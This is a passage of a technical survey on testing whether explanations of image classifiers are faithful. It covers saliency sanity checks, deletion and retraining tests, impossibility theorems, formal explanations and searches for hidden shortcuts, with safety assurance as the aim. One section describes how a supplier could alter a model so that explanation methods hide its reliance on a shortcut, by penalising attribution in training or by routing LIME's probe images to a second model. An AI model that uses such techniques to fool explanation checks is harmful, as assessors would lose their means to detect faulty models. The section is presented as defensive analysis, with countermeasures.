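Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tabular data, where each column already has a meaning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the opposing view from aviation, rail and automotive engineering. It describes linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex or high-dimensional problems, and neural networks as effective on high-dimensional data.

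A short rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist, and Rudin accepts that sparsity, the use of only a few inputs, makes no sense for pixels. She instead offers prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might identify a bird as a sparrow because its head resembles one known sparrow's head and its throat resembles another's throat. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

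This answers only part of the objection, because a neural network still calculates each similarity in the readable weighted sum. Like the named scores in a concept bottleneck model, a similarity could depend partly on a tag or a scanner's brightness, so the developer would still need intervention tests.

Recent research has not removed this difficulty for images, as the results for sparse autoencoders showed. For control systems, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports that established verification tools work on controllers that receive a few physical quantities but do not apply directly to those that receive camera images. Even a modest range of positions can produce a wide range of images, so the calculated range of actions becomes too wide to prove much. Dividing the positions into smaller cells narrows the range of actions but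 requires much more computation.

These findings concern whether people can read or verify a model, not how much accuracy a readable one would lose. A developer has to measure that loss on her own task, as in the ventilator model comparison in the medical cases. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. An assessor could ask for the same figures, with separate results for hazardous cases, because all the extra errors behind a 1% loss of accuracy could occur in those cases.

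### Deploying the readable model

A developer can also train a network, extract a tree from it, and put the tree into service. The network then serves only as a teacher, so its fidelity to the tree no longer matters. In terms of the pattern by Ward and Habli, the tree is a faithful account of the deployed model by definition. VIPER's results show what this can cost in performance:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
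|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees matched their networks' scores, which were the highest possible, and the last scored about 4% lower than its network. The larger benefit is that engineers can repair a tree. After Bastani and colleagues found the fault in simplified Pong, they added one node that chose a safer action near the edge of the screen. They repeated the verification and proved that the repaired tree never loses under the game's assumed physics. Each verification run for this game took just under five seconds.

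Proofs of this kind depend on the model of the physical system. The proof for the pole on a cart covered only the first ten time steps and used a linear approximation of the motion. A developer would have to justify both simplifications before claiming that a real robot will not fall.

A tree that a computer can verify may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the rules behind one action of a VIPER tree, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Verifying the 769-node tree with software therefore does not show that clinicians or drivers understand it. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER does not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

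VIPER's trees also receive positions and speeds instead of pixels. A vehicle with a camera would still need a neural network to locate pedestrians before a tree could decide whether to brake. The developer could verify the braking rule for every combination of distance and speed, but even a correct tree would apply its rule for an empty road if the network missed a pedestrian. The explanation evidence would therefore mainly need to cover the perception network.

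## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Because nobody knows the correct explanation of a perception network in advance, a developer has to test a heatmap indirectly. She can change the network or its input and check whether the heatmap and the output respond as they would if the heatmap were faithful.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

A saliency map that reflects what a classifier has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

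In the weight test, the developer computes a map, replaces the top layer's weights with random numbers and computes the map again. She repeats this layer by layer down the network until every weight is random. In the label test, she shuffles the training labels, so a healthy knee may be labelled "arthritis", and trains a second network to memorise them. This network's maps should differ from the real network's.

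Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and clothing. One of their main measures was rank correlation, which is 1 when the pixels have the same order in both maps and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed: the maps did not change when the weights did |
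| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed in the same way |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Mixed: the maps kept their appearance but not their signs |

The maps that failed looked convincing. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. Selvaraju and colleagues saw the stripes of the "tiger cat" in the combined map, Guided Grad-CAM, so those stripes may have come from edges in the photograph and not from anything the network had learned.

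The mixed result comes from multiplying by the input. Take four pixels with a black baseline:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Trained gradient | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.48 |
| Random gradient | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.24 |

A heatmap that ignores signs highlights pixels 3 and 4 both times. In the same way, a network with random weights could produce a bone-shaped map from a radiograph of white bone on a black background. The developer should therefore test the maps in the form the safety argument will use, with or without signs.

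The tests also work beyond these methods. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that the weight test is reliably passed by methods that score features by removing them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors, as the developer of a pedestrian detector would need to do.

Passing the two tests is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, calls them necessary but not sufficient. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that a method that draws new random noise each time gets an almost perfect score while explaining nothing, because its maps before and after the weights change are unrelated.

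Failing the weight test isn't conclusive either, at least when only the upper layers are randomised. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the change. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around the randomised layer. In one such network, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. They also found that guided backpropagation, which fails the weight test, did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients when they blurred regions of the image and tracked how the output changed.

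Binder and colleagues accept that a good saliency map should depend on the model's weights, but they object to using the randomization test alone or to rank methods. Their argument about intact layers no longer applies when every layer is random, and even then Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced the same maps as it did for the trained model. A developer can reasonably reject a method because of that result, but she needs other tests before she accepts one.

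### Deleting and inserting regions

In a deletion test, the developer removes regions of the image in order of their saliency scores, highest first, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the saliency map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring regions first, so a larger area is better.

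Suppose a radiograph has four patches. A blank image gives a confidence of 0.1, the hospital tag adds 0.6, the joint adds 0.2 and two background patches add nothing. The deletion curves for two maps would be:

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, joint, background, background | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Joint, background, background, tag | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

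The map a radiologist would prefer, which ranks the joint first and the tag last, does worse than random orders, which average 0.50. The insertion areas are 0.75 and 0.35.

Because deletion uses only the order of the patches, it can't detect a wrong score that leaves the order unchanged. A map that scored the tag 0.41 and the joint 0.39 would also get 0.25, although the tag matters three times as much. Guo and colleagues set out formulas for ten measures, some of which compare the scores themselves with the change in output:

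faithfulness correlation = correlation between the total score of the removed patches and the drop in output

If the developer removes one patch at a time, the correct scores have a correlation of 1, and the map with 0.41 and 0.39 has a correlation of 0.84.

### Unnatural images and retraining

The results of both tests depend on how the developer removes a region. A radiograph with half its patches blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing patches mattered. A black rectangle could also look like a metal implant.

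*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). The developer removes the pixels with the highest importance scores from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried useful information, rather than that the gaps were unfamiliar.

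ROAR requires a lot of computation because it trains five networks for each combination of method and removal level. Testing seven methods at five levels would require 175 networks. ROAR can also miss redundant features, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed.

*GANMEX* (2020) points out a drawback that is more serious for a safety argument: ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so its result reflects the dataset more than the particular model. At the two invented hospitals, the tag-reading model classifies 85% of patients correctly. A faithful map would highlight the tag, and ROAR would erase it and train a new network. That network could learn to use the joint instead, which would raise accuracy to 100%, so the faithful map would score poorly on the test.

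ROAR's scores also favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a test on small photographs. When integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy held steady until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better and slightly beat the paper's own method. When the researchers smoothed their method's maps, its result came close to Grad-CAM's.

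ROAD, another test, fills the missing regions with more natural content. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD both have a persistent bias towards blurry maps. To check for this bias, the developer can blur all the maps by the same amount before comparing them.

### The breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the way patches are removed matters on a medical task. Their vision transformer sorted breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They computed maps for 116 test cases with seven methods, removed patches in steps of 5%, and averaged the area under the confidence curve across the classes.

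They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a constant: black, white or the lowest intensity in that scan. Their black and white values were far outside the normal range of the scans. The fourth, attention masking, blocked the transformer from using the patch at all. These are the deletion areas for four of the methods, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
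|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so a developer who ran only this test would have no good evidence that Grad-CAM's maps were better than chance. With attention masking, on the same network, scans and maps, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512, and the intervals are far apart.

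The scores for the random order suggest that painting any patch an extreme black disrupts the network so much that its confidence falls quickly whichever patches are painted first. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that methods perform much like random removal when the replacement is a fixed intensity. Their figures support this for black but not for white, where Grad-CAM clearly beat the random order.

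Attention masking has been considered the most principled of four ways to remove a patch from an image, because it doesn't fill the gap with other pixels. But it works only for transformers, and a network trained on complete scans may respond oddly when patches are missing. A developer using a convolutional network to classify knee scans would have to compare several replacements for the patch, such as a blurred copy or tissue from another part of the image.

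A map's score also depends on what the map is meant to explain. Grad-CAM produces a map for one class, such as "malignant", while plain attention weights are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes, its deletion area, measured with attention masking, rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the value for a random order. A difference in score between a class-specific method and a general one therefore partly reflects the difference in what they explain.

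The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test cases correctly and found 53% of the malignant ones. The ranking of methods may not hold for a better network. But the study is good evidence that a faithfulness score means little unless the developer also reports how she removed the regions and the score for a random order.

### When explanation methods disagree

Different tests can favour different methods, and the methods themselves often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. What mattered most to them was the list of top features, so one of the study's measures is:

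feature agreement = features in both top-k lists ÷ k

Two top-five lists with three features in common would score 0.6. Krishna and colleagues also compared the order and signs of the features.

On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top features the same rank. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

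Two maps can disagree without either being wrong, because their methods may measure different things. For example, integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input's difference from a baseline, while SmoothGrad does not. Agreement doesn't prove that the maps are faithful to the model either, since the methods could share a fault. LIME and SHAP, for instance, hid the same patches when applied to photographs.

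Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. In a safety argument, choosing arbitrarily would let a developer keep whichever explanation looked best.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) offers a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. This may make the explanations easier to use, but an assessor should then give their agreement little weight, because the developer trained the model to produce it.

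### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even an attribution map that does well on faithfulness tests may not provide the information the safety argument needs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution score can infer how the output would change if that feature changed a little.

The theorems cover methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

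A model with one feature shows the problem. Let x be the brightness of a hospital tag, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. A complete method has no choice about the score, which must be f(1) − f(0):

| Model f(x) | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Effect of making the tag slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| Distance between x and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Output rises |
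| Smaller of x and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Smaller of x and 1.5 − x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output falls |

The score can be 0 whether or not the model responds to small changes in the tag. It can also be positive when the output falls as the tag gets brighter.

The main theorem turns this into a limit on any rule for reading the scores. Suppose a developer uses a rule to sort models into those that respond to the tag near its current value and those that don't. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of catching any model that responds, and its specificity is its lowest chance of clearing any model that doesn't. For every complete and linear method:

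specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit. A rule guaranteed to catch at least 90% in the worst case can't be guaranteed to clear more than 10%.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline includes a value outside the range of interest, as a black image usually does. The second is that, for any chosen behavior near the input, the set of possible models includes one that behaves that way there and follows straight segments elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues show that ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

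The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a linear model, which behaves the same way near the input as it does everywhere else. It also doesn't cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, such as the plain gradient, which reliably detects the effect of a sufficiently small change. It doesn't limit what a developer can learn by changing the tag and running the model again.

It is also a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce models like those in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a simple family of one-feature models, the sign of the score is wrong for at least a quarter of the models on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, moved individual features by up to 10% of their range and compared the resulting change in output with the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad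 and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The image result has limited bearing on hospital tags because the experiment changed single pixels, ten for each image, while a tag covers hundreds of pixels. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so a low score for the whole tag can't guarantee that the classifier ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times, as an intervention test does.

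The 2026 preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* presents a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, as the tag and arthritis are at the invented hospitals. The proof relies on there being several different models that fit the data about equally well. A developer who retrains the knee classifier could therefore get a different ranking each time, even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

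### Models altered to look innocent

The tests so far assume that nobody designed the model to defeat them. A supplier whose classifier relies on a tag could alter it so that its explanation maps no longer highlight the tag, while its outputs hardly change.

Suppose the tag's value t is 1 when a tag is present and 0 when it is absent, and the classifier outputs f = t. The gradient for the tag is 1. The supplier replaces the function with this one:

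f = min(1, max(0, 3t − 1))

The output is still 0 without a tag and 1 with one, so every diagnosis stays the same. But the new function is flat at both values, so the gradient for the tag is now 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would still give the tag a score of 1, but a supplier who knew which method the assessor would use could aim at that one. The supplier could retrain the network to minimise a combined loss:

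loss = change in the outputs on real images + λ × attribution on the tag

Here λ sets how hard the training works to hide the tag.

Methods that hide patches have a different weakness. LIME runs the model on images with grey patches, which no hospital produces. A supplier could add a component that detects these images and sends them to a second model that uses only the joint, while real patients' images still go to the classifier that reads the tag. As Krishna and colleagues note, Slack and others have shown that LIME and SHAP are open to attacks and can make an unfair model look fair.

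Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and others in which deliberate changes to an image, too small to see, altered its saliency map.

A randomisation test would not expose an altered model, because the explanation method still depends on the weights. An intervention test can expose one if the edited image looks real. A grey square over the tag could trigger the same component that deceives LIME, so the assurance team should fill the space with ordinary background, or photograph the same knee with and without a tag. The team should also run the explanation method on the exact version of the model that will go into service.

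An honest developer can run into the same problem, because ordinary training also produces flat regions like these.

### Explanations with formal guarantees

Some researchers replace estimated scores with statements that a computer can prove. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, describe several, including the sufficient reason. This is a set of features, S, that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. With x for the input and z for any other possible input:

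f(features in S from x, all other features from z) = f(x), for every z

The pixels of the tag are a sufficient reason for the tag-reading classifier's diagnosis of arthritis, because changing the rest of the image cannot change the result.

A sufficient reason can still leave out a shortcut. If a classifier diagnoses disease whenever it detects a diseased joint or a tag, and a radiograph has both, then each is a sufficient reason by itself, and a developer could truthfully report only the joint. She could find the fault by looking for a contrastive reason on an untagged radiograph of a healthy knee. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose alteration can change the output. The space where a tag could appear would be one, because adding a tag there would change the diagnosis.

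Proving such statements can take a lot of computation. If an input has 40 yes-or-no features and the developer fixes 10 of them, the other 30 can take about 1.07 billion combinations of values. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, and it can do so in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. For a neural network, the corresponding problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

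The definition also covers every possible image, including unrealistic ones. A set of pixels that guarantees "arthritis" for all real radiographs may fail the definition because some pattern of random dots would change the output. To avoid this, the developer can add a second model that recognises realistic inputs and require the guarantee only for those. Amir and colleagues prove that the difficulty of the combined problem then depends mainly on the second model. The problem can become NP-hard even for a decision tree, and any mistake by the second model weakens the guarantee.

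Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, reduce the work by proving less. Their method, ViTaX, concerns one dangerous mistake at a time, such as reading a "Stop" sign as "60 kph". It works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between "Stop" and "60 kph".
2. Take a group of pixels from the top of the ranking and allow each to change by up to ε.
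3. Use a verification tool to calculate a range for each sign's score that covers every such change.
4. Use binary search to find the largest group for which the lowest "Stop" score is still above the highest "60 kph" score.

If the "Stop" score stays between 0.7 and 0.9 and the "60 kph" score between 0.1 and 0.4, no permitted change can make "60 kph" more likely than "Stop". If the "60 kph" range extends to 0.75, the two ranges overlap and the tool can't give this guarantee.

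Binary search keeps the number of verification runs low. An image of 28 by 28 pixels needs about 10 runs, and one of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels needs about 20. The main computational burden is that each run gets harder as the network and image grow. Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on networks for handwritten digits and letters, traffic signs, and an aircraft taxiing task called TaxiNet. These are much smaller problems than a full-size radiograph or a road scene with many pedestrians.

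The size of ε also limits the claim. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the proof covers slight changes in brightness but not the erasure of a white tag from a black background, which changes the tag's pixels by 1. For now, formal explanations are best suited to small networks, or to a readable component such as a braking rule.

### A minimum test protocol

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) suggests a useful way to combine imperfect methods with direct tests. In its system, a language model drafts an explanation of another model. The system then splits the draft into claims, tests the uncertain ones by running the explained model on edited inputs, and marks each tested claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

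One experiment measured how often explanations of models that play a video game led to correct predictions of the models' actions in new situations. Accuracy was 0.46 when the language model's draft explanation was tested by querying the game-playing model, compared with 0.18 when the language model only reflected on its draft. The improvement therefore came from querying the model. An accuracy of 0.46 is still low, so the tests did not make the explanations reliable in general.

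For the knee classifier, an assurance team could apply the same idea with this protocol:

1. **Write down the prediction.** Before seeing the final maps, turn each explanation into a claim that can fail, such as "Blurring the joint will lower the arthritis score by at least 0.2." Record the explanation method, its settings and the pass mark.
2. **Randomise the network.** Compare the maps before and after randomising every weight, both with and without signs, and repeat the comparison with a network trained on shuffled labels. Reject a method whose maps barely change.
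3. **Delete and insert regions.** Use at least two ways of removing them. Report the scores with confidence intervals, next to those for a random order and a fixed blob in the centre. If the map beats the random order under one kind of removal but not another, mark the result as inconclusive.
4. **Run a second method.** Choose one that works differently, such as LIME alongside integrated gradients. Report the feature agreement for all the test images, including those on which the methods conflict.
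5. **Edit the feature itself.** On withheld radiographs, change the joint and a comparison area of the same size. Add the tag to healthy knees and remove it from arthritic ones, using realistic edits. Mark each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive, and give this result priority over the maps.
6. **Test the version that will go into service.** Repeat the protocol after retraining or any other change to the model.

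Overlap with a radiologist's outline does not count towards any of these steps, and a shortcut that nobody has named needs a separate search.

Suppose the maps highlight the joint in 100 withheld radiographs. Blurring the joint lowers the classifier's score, as predicted, in 70 of them and does not in 20. The other 10 edited images look too unnatural to use. The team should report 70 claims as corroborated, 20 as refuted and 10 as inconclusive. Even if all 10 inconclusive claims were correct, the maps would be right about only 80 of the 100 images, too few to support a claim that the classifier relies on the joint in 95% of cases.

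## Looking for a shortcut that nobody has named

The tests in that protocol can expose a hospital tag only if the developer already suspects it. The engineer in the knee scenario received a finished network, and nobody had told her about the tag. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran experiments to find out whether someone in her position could detect such a shortcut from explanations.

### Networks with planted shortcuts

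The researchers used hand radiographs labelled by stage of bone development, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal to the training images of one class, so that the signal predicted that class. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then checked whether each network had learned the shortcut by calculating a spurious score:

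spurious score = images that switch to the linked class when the signal is added ÷ images tested

The linked class is the one whose training images carried the signal. The test uses only images that lack the signal and that the network originally put in another class. If adding the tag to 200 such hand radiographs makes the network classify 180 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.90.

A network that scored above 0.85 for one of the signals counted as faulty, and one that scored below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as sound. These thresholds separate the two groups clearly enough for an experiment, but a safety argument needs a stricter limit, because a "sound" network with a score of 0.09 would still change its answer for 9 in 100 such patients if a tag appeared on their radiographs.

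### What the explanations showed

To compare heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the knee radiographs:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag: faulty network's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
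| False alarm: sound network's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Unknown tag: faulty network's map of an untagged image, against a sound network's map | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Known blur: faulty network's map of a blurred image, against a map of the blurred area alone | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

A highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network is faulty. With integrated gradients, the faulty networks' maps scored 0.47 for similarity to a map of the tag alone, and the sound networks' maps scored 0.41. For the dog photographs, the sound networks' gradient maps were closer to the tag-only map (0.76) than the faulty networks' maps were (0.71). The difference was clearer for the hand radiographs, where integrated gradients gave 0.67 for the faulty networks and 0.46 for the sound ones. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding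 a known tag, but it also gave the most false alarms, and it is one of the methods that failed the weight randomisation test. The blur hardly showed up with any method.

The result for the unknown tag is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a shortcut the user doesn't know about, yet for three of the four methods, the similarity between the faulty and sound networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.35, which is weak on their scale. But the engineer has only one network, so she can't make this comparison. Part of the difference could also be ordinary variation, since two sound networks trained from different random starts may produce different maps.

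Concept analysis did better on false alarms. TCAV did not flag the sound networks as faulty, and it could detect the tag and the stripes when tested for them by name. It had difficulty with the blur even when tested for it by name. When the tests covered only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. A method that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

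They also tried ranking the training images by their influence on the network's error for a given input. For a tagged input, a faulty network's top-ranked training images included more tagged ones, but to find the fault this way, someone has to choose a tagged input and notice the pattern. A common measure of the quality of such rankings is the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the input. This share was higher when the network was faulty, so it could falsely reassure a developer.

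### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). They told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other group uninformed. A control group saw the classifiers' predictions without explanations. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
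|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method led the uninformed participants to conclusively reject the faulty network. The explanations made them more hesitant, with a median rating of 3 compared with 4 in the control group. However, participants who saw influential training images were just as hesitant about the sound network. Among the participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty network.

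Almost half of the participants (99) had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and the task involved dogs. A radiologist and an engineer working together on knee images might do better, but a developer who relies on such a team should test whether it does.

### Information that people miss

Heatmaps may contain a warning that people can't see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a second classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty or a sound network. The score is this classifier's accuracy:

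EDS = explanations assigned to the right kind of network ÷ explanations tested

The planted signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each one, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each, where guessing would score 0.5.

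| Images | Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes | Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Flat shapes | Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3D shapes | Influential training images | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 3D shapes | Extracted concepts | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

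Accuracy was about 0.71 to 0.89 for the flat shapes and varied more widely for the 3D ones. The hardest images lacked the signal and belonged to a class that had never been linked to it. Accuracy on these images with integrated gradients was still 0.59 to 0.69 for the flat shapes and at least 0.98 for the 3D ones, although people could see nothing obviously wrong with the 3D maps.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored at least 0.96 on all three measures they checked, almost the same as ideal heatmaps. But the second classifier's accuracy was 0.51 with the noise and 0.82 with the ideal heatmaps.

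A developer can't apply this method directly, because she doesn't have 200 networks already sorted into faulty and sound ones. To make them, she would have to plant the shortcut herself, so she would have to know what it was. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each second classifier on the same signal, so the scores don't show whether a classifier trained to detect squares would also detect a scanner's contrast setting.

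### Clustering heatmaps over a dataset

A developer with a single network can still look for patterns across thousands of its heatmaps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of every image. It works as follows:

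1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class, usually with LRP, and shrink the maps to a common size.
2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of maps.
3. Use the similarities to find how many well-separated groups there are.
4. Look at typical images and the average map from each group.

With hᵢ for the i-th heatmap and σ for the width of the neighbourhood, a common choice of similarity is:

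sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The algorithm puts these values in a matrix S and calculates the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D holds the row totals of S on its diagonal. The number of eigenvalues near zero indicates the number of groups. For example, if two maps highlight the joint and two highlight the tag, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.19, 0.95 and 0.95. The large gap after 0.19 indicates two groups.

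Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, trained on a public set of 9,963 photographs. It found four groups among the horse pictures. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a source tag in the remaining two, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag. The researchers edited images to confirm the shortcut. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" output, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

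The researchers had already seen the tag in individual heatmaps, so a second discovery is better evidence that clustering works as a search method. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. The researchers had not noticed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy separated the affected images into their own group, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

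*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, also from 2019, extended the method with a score that ranks classes and groups by how clearly they stand apart, so a reviewer can start with the most suspicious ones. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied clustering to brain scans and averaged the heatmaps in each group.

### What later tests of clustering and heatmaps found

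Clustering works less well when the shortcut is complicated or the exceptions are rare. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on small datasets with strong shortcuts. In most of them, a group that broke the pattern, such as smiling faces without the usual bold watermark, had only 8 of the 800 training images. SpRAy performed poorly under these conditions. It also performed poorly when the shortcut was a person's gender, which depends on many small features of a face and so does not produce one distinctive kind of heatmap. But Delzer and Bender used the clusters to label every image, which is harder than noticing that one cluster looks suspicious.

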